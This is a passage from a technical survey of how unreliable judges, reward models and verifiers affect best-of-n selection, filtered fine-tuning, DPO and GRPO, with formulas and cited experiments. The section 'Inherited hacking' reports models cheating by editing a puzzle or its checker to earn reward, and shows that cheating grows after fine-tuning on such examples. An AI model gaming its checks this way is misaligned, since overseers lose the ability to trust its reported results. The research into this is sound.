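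(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ) × (precision − c × (1 − precision))

The second factor doesn't depend on n, so more samples always help if it is positive, and the developer should not sample at all if it is negative. A best number in between can only come from a mixture of prompts. Stroebl and colleagues found that most tasks were either very easy or very hard for a given model. The model solved the easy ones in its first few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program was more likely to be wrong.

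The same thing happens with the example judge. Suppose half the prompts have a solve rate of 50% and half have 2%, and a wrong answer subtracts as much value as a right one adds. The average value per prompt is 0.16 with one sample, peaks at 0.24 with three, and falls towards 0.06 as n grows. By the third sample the judge has accepted something on 88% of the easy prompts, so further samples can add little there, while most of the harmful acceptances on hard prompts are still to come.

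Mixed difficulty also limits what a weak model can achieve by sampling. For several weaker models, the share of correct programs among those that passed the short tests was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt. That share is the highest accuracy these models could reach by sampling, so no number of samples could make up the difference.

Iyengar reports a seemingly opposite pattern, in which stronger models have a higher false positive rate. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings use different denominators. Iyengar counts false positives as a share of wrong programs, and a strong model's rare mistakes tend to be subtle enough to pass. Stroebl and colleagues' ceiling depends on false positives as a share of accepted programs, which stays low for a strong model because it writes so few wrong programs.

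A model can have both a higher false positive rate and higher precision than another model. For example, if tests accept every correct program, a hypothetical model with a 10% solve rate and a 2% false positive rate has a precision of 85%, while one with a 90% solve rate and a 30% false positive rate has a precision of 97%.

Reward models also accepted the stronger model's wrong answers more often, but here the cause was easier to fix. On MATH-500, 16 out of 19 reward models passed more of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from Llama-3.1-8B at a fixed threshold. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each policy so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about what chance would produce. The reward models had been giving higher scores to all of the larger model's answers, both right and wrong. A developer who changes the policy therefore needs to reset the threshold.

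### The gain from numerical scores

If the judge gives numerical scores, the developer can return the highest-scoring sample instead of a random accepted one. This is simplest to analyse when the scores and true qualities of a prompt's samples follow a joint normal distribution. Let r be the correlation between score and quality among a prompt's samples, and σ the standard deviation of their quality.

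The highest of n scores lies on average eₙ standard deviations above the mean score. This number is 0.56 for two samples, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. Under a joint normal distribution, a sample whose score is z standard deviations above the mean has an expected quality rσz above the mean. The expected gain over a random sample is therefore

gain = r × σ × eₙ

A perfect judge has an r of 1, so its gain is σ × eₙ. Recovery is an unreliable judge's gain, r × σ × eₙ, divided by that of a perfect judge, so it equals r, the within-prompt correlation, for any number of samples.

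If the quality of the lease summaries has a standard deviation of one point, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 gains about 0.5 points from four samples and 0.9 from 16. More samples can make up for a weaker judge, but the number needed rises steeply as the correlation falls, because eₙ grows slowly. Matching a perfect judge's gain from four samples takes about 32 samples at a correlation of 0.5 and more than 8,000 at 0.27.

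The rule approximately holds for the judges Landesberg tested with four candidates. GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.27 and a recovery of 21%, and the other five judges also came within six percentage points of the rule. The ties described earlier may explain part of GPT-5's shortfall, because marking down one bad answer raises the correlation but leaves the choice among the tied others to chance. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scoring scales, repeated scoring and separate criteria all improved selection among AI agents' attempts.

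### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed that drawing more samples can make the selected answer worse, whereas the normal model predicts that it always helps. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, is the starting point for later studies of the problem. Human judgement is too expensive to collect for thousands of samples, so they used a large reward model instead and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they used a small model's score to select from more samples, the large model's score first rose and then fell, which they called *overoptimisation*.

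To put different amounts of selection on one scale, they measured how far best-of-n moves the distribution of answers from the original policy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average log of how much more likely an answer is after selection than before. Consider an answer that scores higher than a fraction u of the policy's answers. Best-of-n multiplies its probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. Averaging the log of that factor over the selected answers gives

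KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

as long as there are no ties. The result is the same for every judge and prompt, since it depends only on how the scores rank the answers. It is 0.64 for four samples, 1.84 for 16 and 8.0 for 8,192, so even enormous values of n move the distribution only modestly.

Gao and colleagues found that, with d as the square root of this divergence, the true reward in best-of-n followed

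true reward = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data and the original policy's reward is set to zero. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines.

The first term matches the normal model closely. The ratio of eₙ to d is between 1.28 and 1.34 for every n from 2 to 1,000, so the normal model predicts almost a straight line in d, with a slope of about 1.3 × r × σ. The β term measures how far the judge's errors depart from that model. But the curve was fitted to one set of experiments, and it doesn't show which errors cause the decline.

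### Errors at the top of the score range

Later work traced the decline to the samples with the highest scores. Suppose a judge's score equals the true quality, except that one sample in 1,000 gets the maximum score regardless of its quality. That maximum is five standard deviations above the mean, a level ordinary samples almost never reach. The within-prompt correlation between score and quality is then about 0.99. The expected quality of the selected answer, in standard deviations above the mean, is as follows.

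| Samples | Perfect judge | Judge with rare errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | about 0 |

If a judge gives about one sample in a thousand an undeserved maximum score, the error rarely comes up with 16 samples. With 10,000, about ten samples get that score, and best-of-n always selects one of them. That sample is no better than a typical one, so the extra computation hasn't improved the result. The correlation between the judge's scores and true quality doesn't show this problem, because it averages over all samples, while large-n selection uses only the top few.

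Iyengar proves the general result that, for answers that are either right or wrong, the success rate of top-score selection tends to the precision at the top of the score range as n grows. This can be higher or lower than the average precision among accepted samples. Choosing the top answer by a score that combined many judges and reward models got 86–93% of MATH-500 problems right, compared with about 81% for picking an answer that a judge had accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, choosing by the same score got 43% right, while using a single accept-or-reject verdict got 46–49%.

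Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, reach the same limit from the judge's *ROC curve*. This curve shows the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible acceptance threshold. A very strict threshold gives a point near the origin, where both rates are close to zero, and the slope there is the ratio of TPR to FPR among the highest-scoring samples. In the limit of many samples,

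odds of success = (slope at the origin) × p / (1 − p)

This is the odds rule for accept-or-reject judges, with the ratio taken at the top of the range. Best-of-n approaches this limit as n grows, and so does drawing samples until one passes a threshold, as the threshold gets stricter. The second method, which Dorner and colleagues call rejection sampling although it involves no training, needs fewer samples on average to approach the limit because it stops as soon as a sample scores high enough.

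They also prove that best-of-n never gets worse as n grows if the judge's ROC curve is concave, meaning that it flattens steadily from left to right. With such a curve, a higher score always indicates a higher chance of being right. Overoptimisation, where more samples do harm, can therefore happen on right-or-wrong questions only if the judge's scores are less reliable in some higher range than in a lower one, as with the judge that gives undeserved maximum scores.

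Small trials reveal little about this part of the curve. With two samples, the gain in accuracy over one sample is

p × (1 − p) × (2A − 1)

where A is the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Two judges with the same A give the same result for best-of-2, even if one of them has a serious flaw at the top of its range. Dorner and colleagues prove that success observed up to any fixed n is compatible with success later approaching either 0 or 100%. This makes it risky to fit a curve such as Gao and colleagues' at small n and extend it.

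In their experiments, Qwen and Llama models scored answers to mathematics problems from 0 to 10, with five scores averaged per answer. On one question from GSM8K, a set of school problems, several judges performed almost identically with up to three samples and then diverged. On the whole set, a judge with 4 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion when few samples were drawn, and fell behind only with more.

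### Light and heavy tails

Quality that varies continuously needs a different analysis because there is no fixed precision to converge to. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as true quality plus an error and examines the average quality of samples that score above a threshold as the threshold rises without limit. Best-of-n is similar because the top score exceeds any reachable threshold once n is large enough.

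How much of the gain survives depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If the judge's error is *light-tailed*, as a normally distributed error is, an error twice as large is far more than twice as rare. A very high score then most likely comes from high quality combined with a favourable error, so selecting for the score also selects for quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that average quality rises without limit as selection gets stronger, if quality has no upper bound and the error is independent of quality and has a light enough tail.

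A *heavy-tailed* error is huge much more often than a normal error. A very high score then most likely comes from a single enormous error, and a sample with such an error is no better than average. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, average quality falls back to what it would be without selection. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

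To see which case applies in practice, they examined the scores of two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They also searched directly for texts that Starling would score highly. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama, so no feasible number of samples would include it. Someone who can search for inputs could exploit a flaw like that, but best-of-n selects only from texts the policy plausibly writes.

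Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, which should have prevented the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, and they give an example of how little dependence it takes. Suppose quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores an answer exactly right if its quality is more than one standard deviation from the average, and otherwise makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet a score of 6 almost always belongs to a mediocre answer with a large error, because answers whose quality is 6 are far rarer. Raising the minimum score for selection from 1 to 3 lowers the average quality of the selected answers from about 0.7 to about 0.3. At higher minimum scores, the average never exceeds 1, the top of the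 range in which the judge makes errors.

An unbiased judge can therefore still cause best-of-n to pick the wrong answer if its scores are noisiest for ordinary answers. The same would happen if it scored polished but empty answers erratically and excellent ones consistently.

### Softening the selection

How much damage can errors do if nothing is known about their shape? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, answer this using only the judge's mean squared error ε² on the policy's samples. With rewards between 0 and 1, and n large enough, they show that best-of-n falls short of a chosen better policy by at most roughly

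C × log(1/ε) / n + √n × ε

up to constant factors. C measures how rare the better policy's answers are in the original policy's output. If the better policy always gives a correct answer, in the same proportions as the original does when it is right, C is 1/p.

The first term is the risk that the pool contains no good answer, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the risk that the winner's score is wrong. The winner's squared error can't exceed the sum of the squared errors of all n samples, which averages n × ε², so the winner's expected error is at most √n × ε. If ε is 0.05, this bound is 0.2 for 16 samples and 1, the entire range of the reward, for 400.

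This is a worst case, in which the squared error is concentrated in rare samples that selection is bound to pick. Huang and colleagues prove that such cases exist, so removing the second term requires stronger assumptions about the judge. They also show that no choice of n fully solves the problem in general. A small n protects against errors but misses good answers, and n is the only setting best-of-n has to adjust.

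Their alternative gives high-scoring samples a better chance without guaranteeing that the highest one wins. It works as follows.

1. Draw n samples and score them.
2. Give each sample the weight (score − λ)/β, or zero if its score is below the cutoff λ. Set λ so that the average weight is 1.
3. Go through samples one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

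The developer chooses β. A larger value spreads the choice over more samples, and a smaller one brings it closer to best-of-n.

In the example of the eight lease summaries, the judge gave its highest score, 9, to summary E, which stated the wrong notice period. If those eight are everything the policy can write and β is 2, the cutoff is about 3.8 and the method returns E 32% of the time instead of always. The chance of a good summary is 60%, compared with zero for best-of-8 and 50% for a random pick. The method limits how much any one score can affect the choice, but it still favours E over every other summary because it can't detect which high score is mistaken.

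Huang and colleagues prove that, with β set correctly, this method's guarantee is within a constant factor of the best that any method could achieve with the same information. For any fixed β, the guarantee also doesn't weaken as n grows, so the developer can draw as many samples as the budget allows. They tested the method on mathematics and science questions with reward models of different sizes. The table shows how accuracy on GSM8K changed with up to 8,192 samples, relative to a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model.

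| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | Softened selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Choosing a better judge helped far more here than choosing a better selection rule. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n was worse than not selecting at all, and softening removed that loss but produced little gain. With the two strongest, softening made almost no difference. These figures use the best β for each case, which a developer would have to find by testing against correct answers.

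### Setting n and the threshold from a pilot

A developer who has some correct answers can also use them to decide how many samples to draw and how strictly to judge those samples. Iyengar's method fits the success formula to a small labelled pilot, typically 32 samples per task, and picks the combination of policy, number of samples and judging effort with the highest predicted success. In tests on new tasks, the best version of the method for each setting came within about 0.8 percentage points of the best combination in hindsight. Every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in some setting. For example, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on the mathematics problems, because small budgets did not cover even one of its samples.

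For the bug-fixing agent, the best threshold depended on the number of attempts. The method used no judge with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more, as rejecting a good fix did less harm when there were more attempts. With two or more attempts, up to the 16 tested, returning the highest-scoring fix did better than using any threshold.

Predicting the results of top-score selection was harder. Beyond the pilot, Iyengar's forecasts for the bug-fixing agent were off by 3.3 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for extending a fitted curve. The forecasts were very sensitive to the assumed shape of the top of the score distribution. Replacing the observed tail with a normal one turned an overestimate of 5 points into an underestimate of 7.

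## What happens to a model trained on the samples a judge accepts?

In best-of-n, a bad answer that the judge accepts reaches one user. If the developer fine-tunes on the accepted samples, the same answer becomes an example for the policy to imitate on other prompts. The share of training samples that are good is then the judge's precision.

Training on accepted samples dates from 2022, when STaR fine-tuned a model on its own reasoning whenever the final answer was right. In 2023, ReST filtered samples with a reward model over several rounds.

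### Purity and the odds rule

As in best-of-n, keeping only the samples the judge accepts multiplies the odds of a good answer by TPR/FPR. If the policy learns to reproduce the distribution of accepted samples exactly, its new solve rate equals the purity of those samples, so each round of training multiplies its odds of a good answer by TPR/FPR.

With a judge that has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, best-of-n can raise a 20% solve rate to at most 69%. When the model is trained on the accepted samples, the second round starts at 69% and raises the solve rate to 95%. A third round raises it above 99%.

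By this rule, every round helps as long as the TPR exceeds the FPR. But the rule assumes that both rates are fixed, and filtering changes the mix of errors that reach the judge.

### Errors the judge always accepts

Suppose 20% of a policy's samples are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of them. Another 79% contain ordinary errors, and the judge accepts 5% of these. The last 1% contain an error that the judge always accepts. Each round, the policy learns to match the distribution of accepted samples exactly.

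| Rounds | Correct | Ordinary errors | Always-accepted errors | Share the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 79.0% | 1.0% | 23% |
| 1 | 78.4% | 17.2% | 4.4% | 76% |
| 2 | 93.1% | 1.1% | 5.7% | 90% |
| 3 | 93.5% | 0.1% | 6.4% | 91% |
| 10 | 87.5% | about 0 | 12.5% | 91% |
| 20 | 70.9% | about 0 | 29.1% | 93% |

Filtering removes the ordinary errors but leaves the one the judge always accepts, so the judge's average false positive rate rises from 6% to 24%, then 84%, then 99%. If it had stayed at 6%, the policy would be 99.9% correct after three rounds. After the third round, the false positive rate is higher than the true positive rate, and further training makes the policy worse. After 29 rounds, most answers contain the error the judge always accepts.

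False negatives contribute to the decline. If the judge accepted every correct answer, the correct share would level off at about 95%. Because it rejects one correct answer in ten, the errors it never rejects slowly make up a larger share. The judge's acceptance rate still rises every round, so a developer who watches only that number sees what looks like steady improvement.

The example assumes that the judge stays the same, that each class keeps its acceptance rate, and that no other data enters training. It also assumes that the model imitates its training data perfectly, which real fine-tuning does not achieve. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of the result for a judge that picks one of several samples, favouring higher scores. With repeated retraining, the model converges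 to producing only the highest-scoring outputs that the original model could produce.

They also prove that including original data in every round limits how far the model can drift. In the example, if half of each training set came from the starting policy's unfiltered samples, the always-accepted errors would level off at about 5%. But the correct share would settle at only 53%, because the unfiltered samples would keep reintroducing ordinary errors. In image generation, the 2025 paper *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* deliberately corrupted 20% of preference pairs and found that a limited amount of real data did not repair the damage.

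Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, reach a similar result for linear regression. Their judge has its own estimate of the true parameters and accepts data points consistent with it. Early rounds can improve the model because filtering reduces random variation. With enough data, later rounds pull the model towards the judge's estimate, including its errors. A stricter judge speeds this up but doesn't change the estimate the model approaches.

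Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 real images of handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its outputs that a judge rated most realistic. With a strong judge, the generator performed almost as well as one trained on 60,000 real images. With weaker judges, the gains stopped early or reversed. A language model retrained for 15 rounds on its best news summaries also improved and then levelled off, but the filter compared each summary with a reference, so the result is only weak evidence about biased judges.

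*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B answered school mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and Qwen trained on a stronger model's corrections of the rejected ones. By GPT-4o-mini's judgments, about 3% of the answers delivered to users were wrong in every round, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. Training on the corrections made Qwen worse in this single run, so the experiment shows that a serious decline may not show up in the judge's figures, but it doesn't demonstrate the selection effect in the table.

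Before any training, GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. A judge's false-positive rate can therefore rise as a policy improves even without a special class of error, as Iyengar found with programming tests.

### How much purity matters in practice

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) directly varied purity, the share of training solutions that passed every hidden test. Their policy, a lightly trained Qwen3-4B, solved 20.4% of held-out programming problems on the first attempt. They built training sets of 1,300 of its own solutions, which covered the same problems but differed in purity. The gains are averages over 23 training runs.

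| Purity | Gain in first-attempt accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 points |
| 87.5% | 6.3 points |
| 75% | 5.4 points |
| 50% | 3.6 points |
| 25% | 1.9 points |

The gain was almost exactly proportional to purity, so data that was half correct produced half the benefit. Purity had a much weaker effect than under the idealised rule, where a policy trained only on correct samples would always be right and one trained only on wrong samples never would be. When Zhou and colleagues trained on wrong programs alone, first-attempt accuracy barely moved, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell by 3.2 points. A round of fine-tuning on this scale moves the policy only part of the way towards its data, so the odds rule predicts the direction of change better than its size.

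Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, made a similar comparison with solutions written by a stronger model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one solution per problem that passed the tests and, in a separate run, on one solution to each of the same problems that failed. The model trained on passing solutions scored 3 points higher. They also had GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose one solution per problem. The resulting models did about as well as one trained on solutions that had passed a detailed set of tests, even though each judge's choices overlapped with the test-selected solutions by only about a third.

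Better filtering doesn't guarantee an improvement over the starting model. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports that a Qwen3-4B model trained on 5,000 verified solutions solved slightly fewer problems on the first attempt than before training, but more within five or ten attempts. Training on 5,000 randomly chosen solutions lowered first-attempt accuracy more.

Several rounds can keep helping if the filter reliably detects the property that matters. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote small computer games, and the filter kept those that a game engine launched without errors. Three rounds raised the share that launched without errors from 8.8% to 42.2% on kinds of game not in the training data. One round with a looser check, which accepted 887 of 888 projects, produced no gain.

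The strict filter accepted only games that launched cleanly, which was also the main measure of success, so it had no false positives by that measure. According to a judge not used in training, the number of games that launched and matched their brief also rose, from 5.0 to 14.4 per hundred.

### Correct answers that the judge rejects

To measure the effect of losing good examples, Zhou and colleagues hid three quarters of the correct solutions to each problem but kept the number of correct solutions per problem in the training set the same. Accuracy changed by only 0.03 points. Replacing a quarter of the set with wrong solutions lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

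That design protected the hard problems by keeping every problem in the training set. In ordinary filtering, a hard prompt may have only one correct sample, which the judge may reject. Suppose the developer draws eight samples per prompt and the judge's TPR falls from 0.9 to 0.45. For prompts with a 50% solve rate, the share with at least one accepted correct sample falls from 99% to 87%. For prompts with a 5% solve rate, it falls from 31% to 17%, so nearly half of the hard prompts that had an accepted correct sample no longer have one.

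Gureja and colleagues saw this thinning. Requiring each solution to pass two model-written tests instead of one improved the trained model by 3 points, but requiring three or four made it worse. The stricter filters had removed a larger share of the hard problems. In a separate comparison, a model trained on a set weighted towards hard problems scored 6 points higher than one trained on a set weighted towards easy problems, even though solutions had to pass only 60% of their tests.

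Many of the rejected solutions may have been correct. Human programmers wrote new tests for a sample of them, and 49% of the sample passed, though some of those solutions could still contain faults that the new tests missed. Accepting solutions that passed most of their tests helped when the tests were thorough, but let in too many wrong programs when the tests were simple.

Easy problems can also crowd out hard ones because they produce more accepted samples. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) found that keeping every accepted solution gave worse results than keeping only the first accepted solution to each problem. The larger set may have given too much weight to easy problems or included more poor solutions that passed the filter.

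Even a judge that never accepts a bad answer can narrow the range of solutions a policy writes, if it accepts some kinds of correct answer more often than others. Suppose 90% of correct solutions use a standard method, which the judge accepts 95% of the time, and 10% use an unusual one, which it accepts half the time. If the policy learns to reproduce the accepted solutions exactly in each round, the unusual method's share falls to 5.5% after one round and 1.6% after three.

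### Preference pairs

Fine-tuning on accepted samples ignores the rejected ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) uses both. For each prompt, the developer takes one sample that the judge scored high (the chosen answer) and one that it scored low (the rejected answer). Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It works with a margin

d = β × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]

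where π is the current policy, π₀ is the policy before training, and β sets the scale. The loss is −log σ(d), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), and each pair's push on the margin is proportional to σ(−d). Pairs that the policy already ranks as labelled therefore have little influence.

A reversed pair, with the better answer labelled as rejected, pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and its weight grows as the policy improves. If training on other pairs has led the policy to prefer good answers by a margin of 2, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.12, while a reversed pair has a margin of −2 and a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much.

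Random reversals still tend to weaken a preference without overturning it. If 20% of otherwise similar pairs are reversed, the pushes balance at a margin of log 4, or about 1.4, which still favours the better answer. At 50%, they balance at zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a correction for a known reversal rate ε:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss as labelled − ε × loss with labels swapped] / (1 − 2ε)

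This removes the bias on average, but the denominator reaches zero at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The method also assumes that every pair is equally likely to be reversed. A judge that favours confident prose reverses some kinds of pair much more often than others, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the chance of a reversal from features of the pair.

Individual reversed pairs are hard to find when the answers are close. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that if a label is as likely to be reversed as not, even someone who knows the true margin d will be wrong about whether it was reversed with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). This probability is 12% at a margin of 2 and 38% at a margin of 0.5.

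Many flawed pairs contain two samples of the same quality rather than a reversed preference. In the lease example from the first section, the judge accepted three good summaries and one bad one, and rejected one good summary and three bad ones. Of the 16 possible pairs of an accepted and a rejected summary, 9 are correct, 1 is reversed, and 6 contain two summaries of the same quality. Pairing the summaries with the judge's highest and lowest scores matches E with H, and both are bad. Training on that pair makes the policy more likely to write fluent summaries with a wrong notice period.

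In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often the accepted solution is wrong when developers draw many samples to find a pair of one accepted and one rejected solution. They grouped mathematics problems by the number of attempts needed to find a pair, and human experts checked accepted solutions from each group. The experts found that 28% were wrong when two attempts were enough, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. As the odds rule predicts, accepted solutions were less likely to be correct on harder problems. Two language-model judges put the error rate in the hardest group at only 24% and 13%.

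Rao and colleagues also ran four rounds of DPO on Llama-3.1-8B after changing 20% of the answer key to "0", so that the filter rewarded a specific wrong answer. With 16 samples per problem, average accuracy rose from 19.5% after the first round to 20.8% after the third, then fell to 19.1% after the fourth. This rise and fall resembles the three-class example, but the changes are small.

The same test also shows that avoiding false positives isn't enough. With only two samples per problem, the search found a solution matching the false "0" in 4.3% of cases, down from 28.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 20.0% to 12.7%. Rao and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to a shortage of useful pairs.

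### Inherited hacking

An error can seem harmless after fine-tuning and become a problem later. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another. A model could solve the puzzle, or cheat by changing the puzzle or the checker. It earned the training reward by passing the checker, and a separate calculation showed whether it had solved the original puzzle.

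Researchers collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and used a program to keep only the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were cheats that o4-mini had produced without any encouragement. A language-model judge that accepted the same cheats would have produced the same training set.

When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on the filtered attempts before reinforcement learning. Cheating rates were still close to zero after fine-tuning, but during reinforcement learning they peaked at 80–90% of attempts for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Two smaller models cheated in less than 20% of attempts, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, so a few bad examples don't affect every model in the same way.

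Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the training set before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, and cheating then stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried. The reward still had the same loophole, so the difference in cheating came from the roughly 190 examples.

The share of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. In a further test with 2,000 training examples, Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time even when only 5% of the examples, about 100, were cheats. The original set contained more cheats, but the same model cheated less than 20% of the time after training on it. Two other small models also cheated least with the 5% set.

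*Right in the Right Way* (2026) also found rapid cheating in this environment, after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B on data with 10% cheats. But in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, the same model learned to cheat without any demonstrations, so the result is weak evidence that the cheating came from the fine-tuning data.

### One round of filtering and continued training

A single round of filtering gives the policy only one chance to learn answers that the judge wrongly accepts. If such an answer occurs once in 100,000 samples and the developer draws 20,000, there is an 82% chance that it never appears. If it does appear, choosing the best of eight samples can multiply its probability by at most eight.

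Repeated rounds of selection and training compound the increase in errors that the judge rewards. Suppose one sample in 10,000 contains an error that always gets the top score, and the policy learns to match the distribution of samples chosen by best-of-eight selection exactly. About one sample in 1,250 contains the error after one round, and 96% of samples contain it after five.

Reinforcement learning draws new samples after every update, so the policy can also move towards and exploit errors that were too rare to appear at the start. Ferbach and colleagues show how repeated filtering comes to resemble reinforcement learning. When the judge picks from a very large number of candidates, t rounds of filtering have the same effect as reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength 1/t for drifting from the original model. The equivalent penalty is therefore a tenth as strong after ten rounds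 as after one.

False negatives also affect the two methods differently. Hiding correct solutions did almost no harm in Zhou and colleagues' filtering experiment, but when they used GRPO and rejected a quarter of the correct solutions, training pushed the policy away from the rejected solutions. By the end, 61% of the policy's training samples were correct, compared with 70% under an accurate checker.

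A developer who filters over several rounds can keep some of the protection of a single round by restarting from the base model each time and keeping trusted data in the training set. Zhou and colleagues did both in the game experiment, including the same 111 trusted projects in every round.

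## What do random judge errors do to reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning with an unreliable judge is easiest to predict when the judge's errors are random, because the policy can't learn to trigger them and the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates stay fixed. Rad and colleagues show that whether GRPO then makes a policy better or worse depends on J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.

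### The gap between good and bad samples

Suppose the judge gives a reward of 1 to samples it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. Good samples then get an average reward equal to the TPR, and bad samples get an average equal to the FPR, so the two averages differ by J. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from every sample, which leaves this difference unchanged, and then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. The gap between the average advantages of good and bad samples is therefore

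gap = J / σ

If p is the policy's solve rate on the prompt, the judge accepts a share s = FPR + J × p of the samples, and σ is √(s(1 − s)). The formula is approximate for small groups because their mean and standard deviation vary by chance.

If half the samples for a prompt are bad and the judge has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3, then J is 0.5, the judge accepts 55% of the samples, and σ is about 0.5, so the gap is about 1.0. Good samples get an average advantage of about +0.5 and bad ones about −0.5. With a perfect judge the averages would be +1 and −1, a gap of 2.0, so the unreliable judge still pushes the policy in the right direction, but about half as strongly.

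The loss is larger on hard prompts. At a solve rate of 2%, a perfect judge's rewards hardly vary, so σ is only 0.14 and the gap is 7.1, which is how GRPO normally amplifies rare successes. The unreliable judge accepts so many bad samples that σ is 0.46 and the gap is 1.1, about a seventh as large. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed, but by their formula this holds only for prompts of medium difficulty.

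### From the gap to the speed of learning

To see how the gap changes the solve rate, Rad and colleagues first model a prompt as a choice between a good answer and a bad one. A single parameter z controls the choice through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

1. Raising z slightly raises the log-probability of a good answer at a rate of 1 − p and lowers that of a bad answer at a rate of p.
2. GRPO weights these effects by how often each answer occurs and by its average advantage, so the average change in z is proportional to p(1 − p) × gap.
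3. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

Multiplying these together gives the learning equation

rate of change of p = η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the step size. J is the only factor that can be negative. If J is positive, the solve rate rises towards 100%. If J is zero, the solve rate only drifts by chance, and if J is negative, it falls towards zero. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", because random errors that leave J above zero slow the policy down without changing where it ends up.

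The last factor makes learning slow on prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves, and a solve rate of exactly zero stays at zero. False negatives also slow learning near the end. If the judge accepts every good sample, σ shrinks as the policy improves, which strengthens the remaining signal, and the share of bad answers falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps. If the judge rejects some good samples, σ stays well above zero and the share falls only in proportion to 1/t. Halving the remaining errors then requires doubling the total number of steps, instead of increasing it by about 40%.

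### Tests with simulated errors

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems. They used unit tests as the accurate checker and flipped individual verdicts at random to produce the desired error rates. Each run lasted 1,410 steps with eight samples per prompt, and each figure below is the average of five runs. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems.

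| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose in every setting where J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and collapsed when J was negative. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up with the clean one, so they are better evidence about how noise affects the speed of learning than about how it affects final accuracy.

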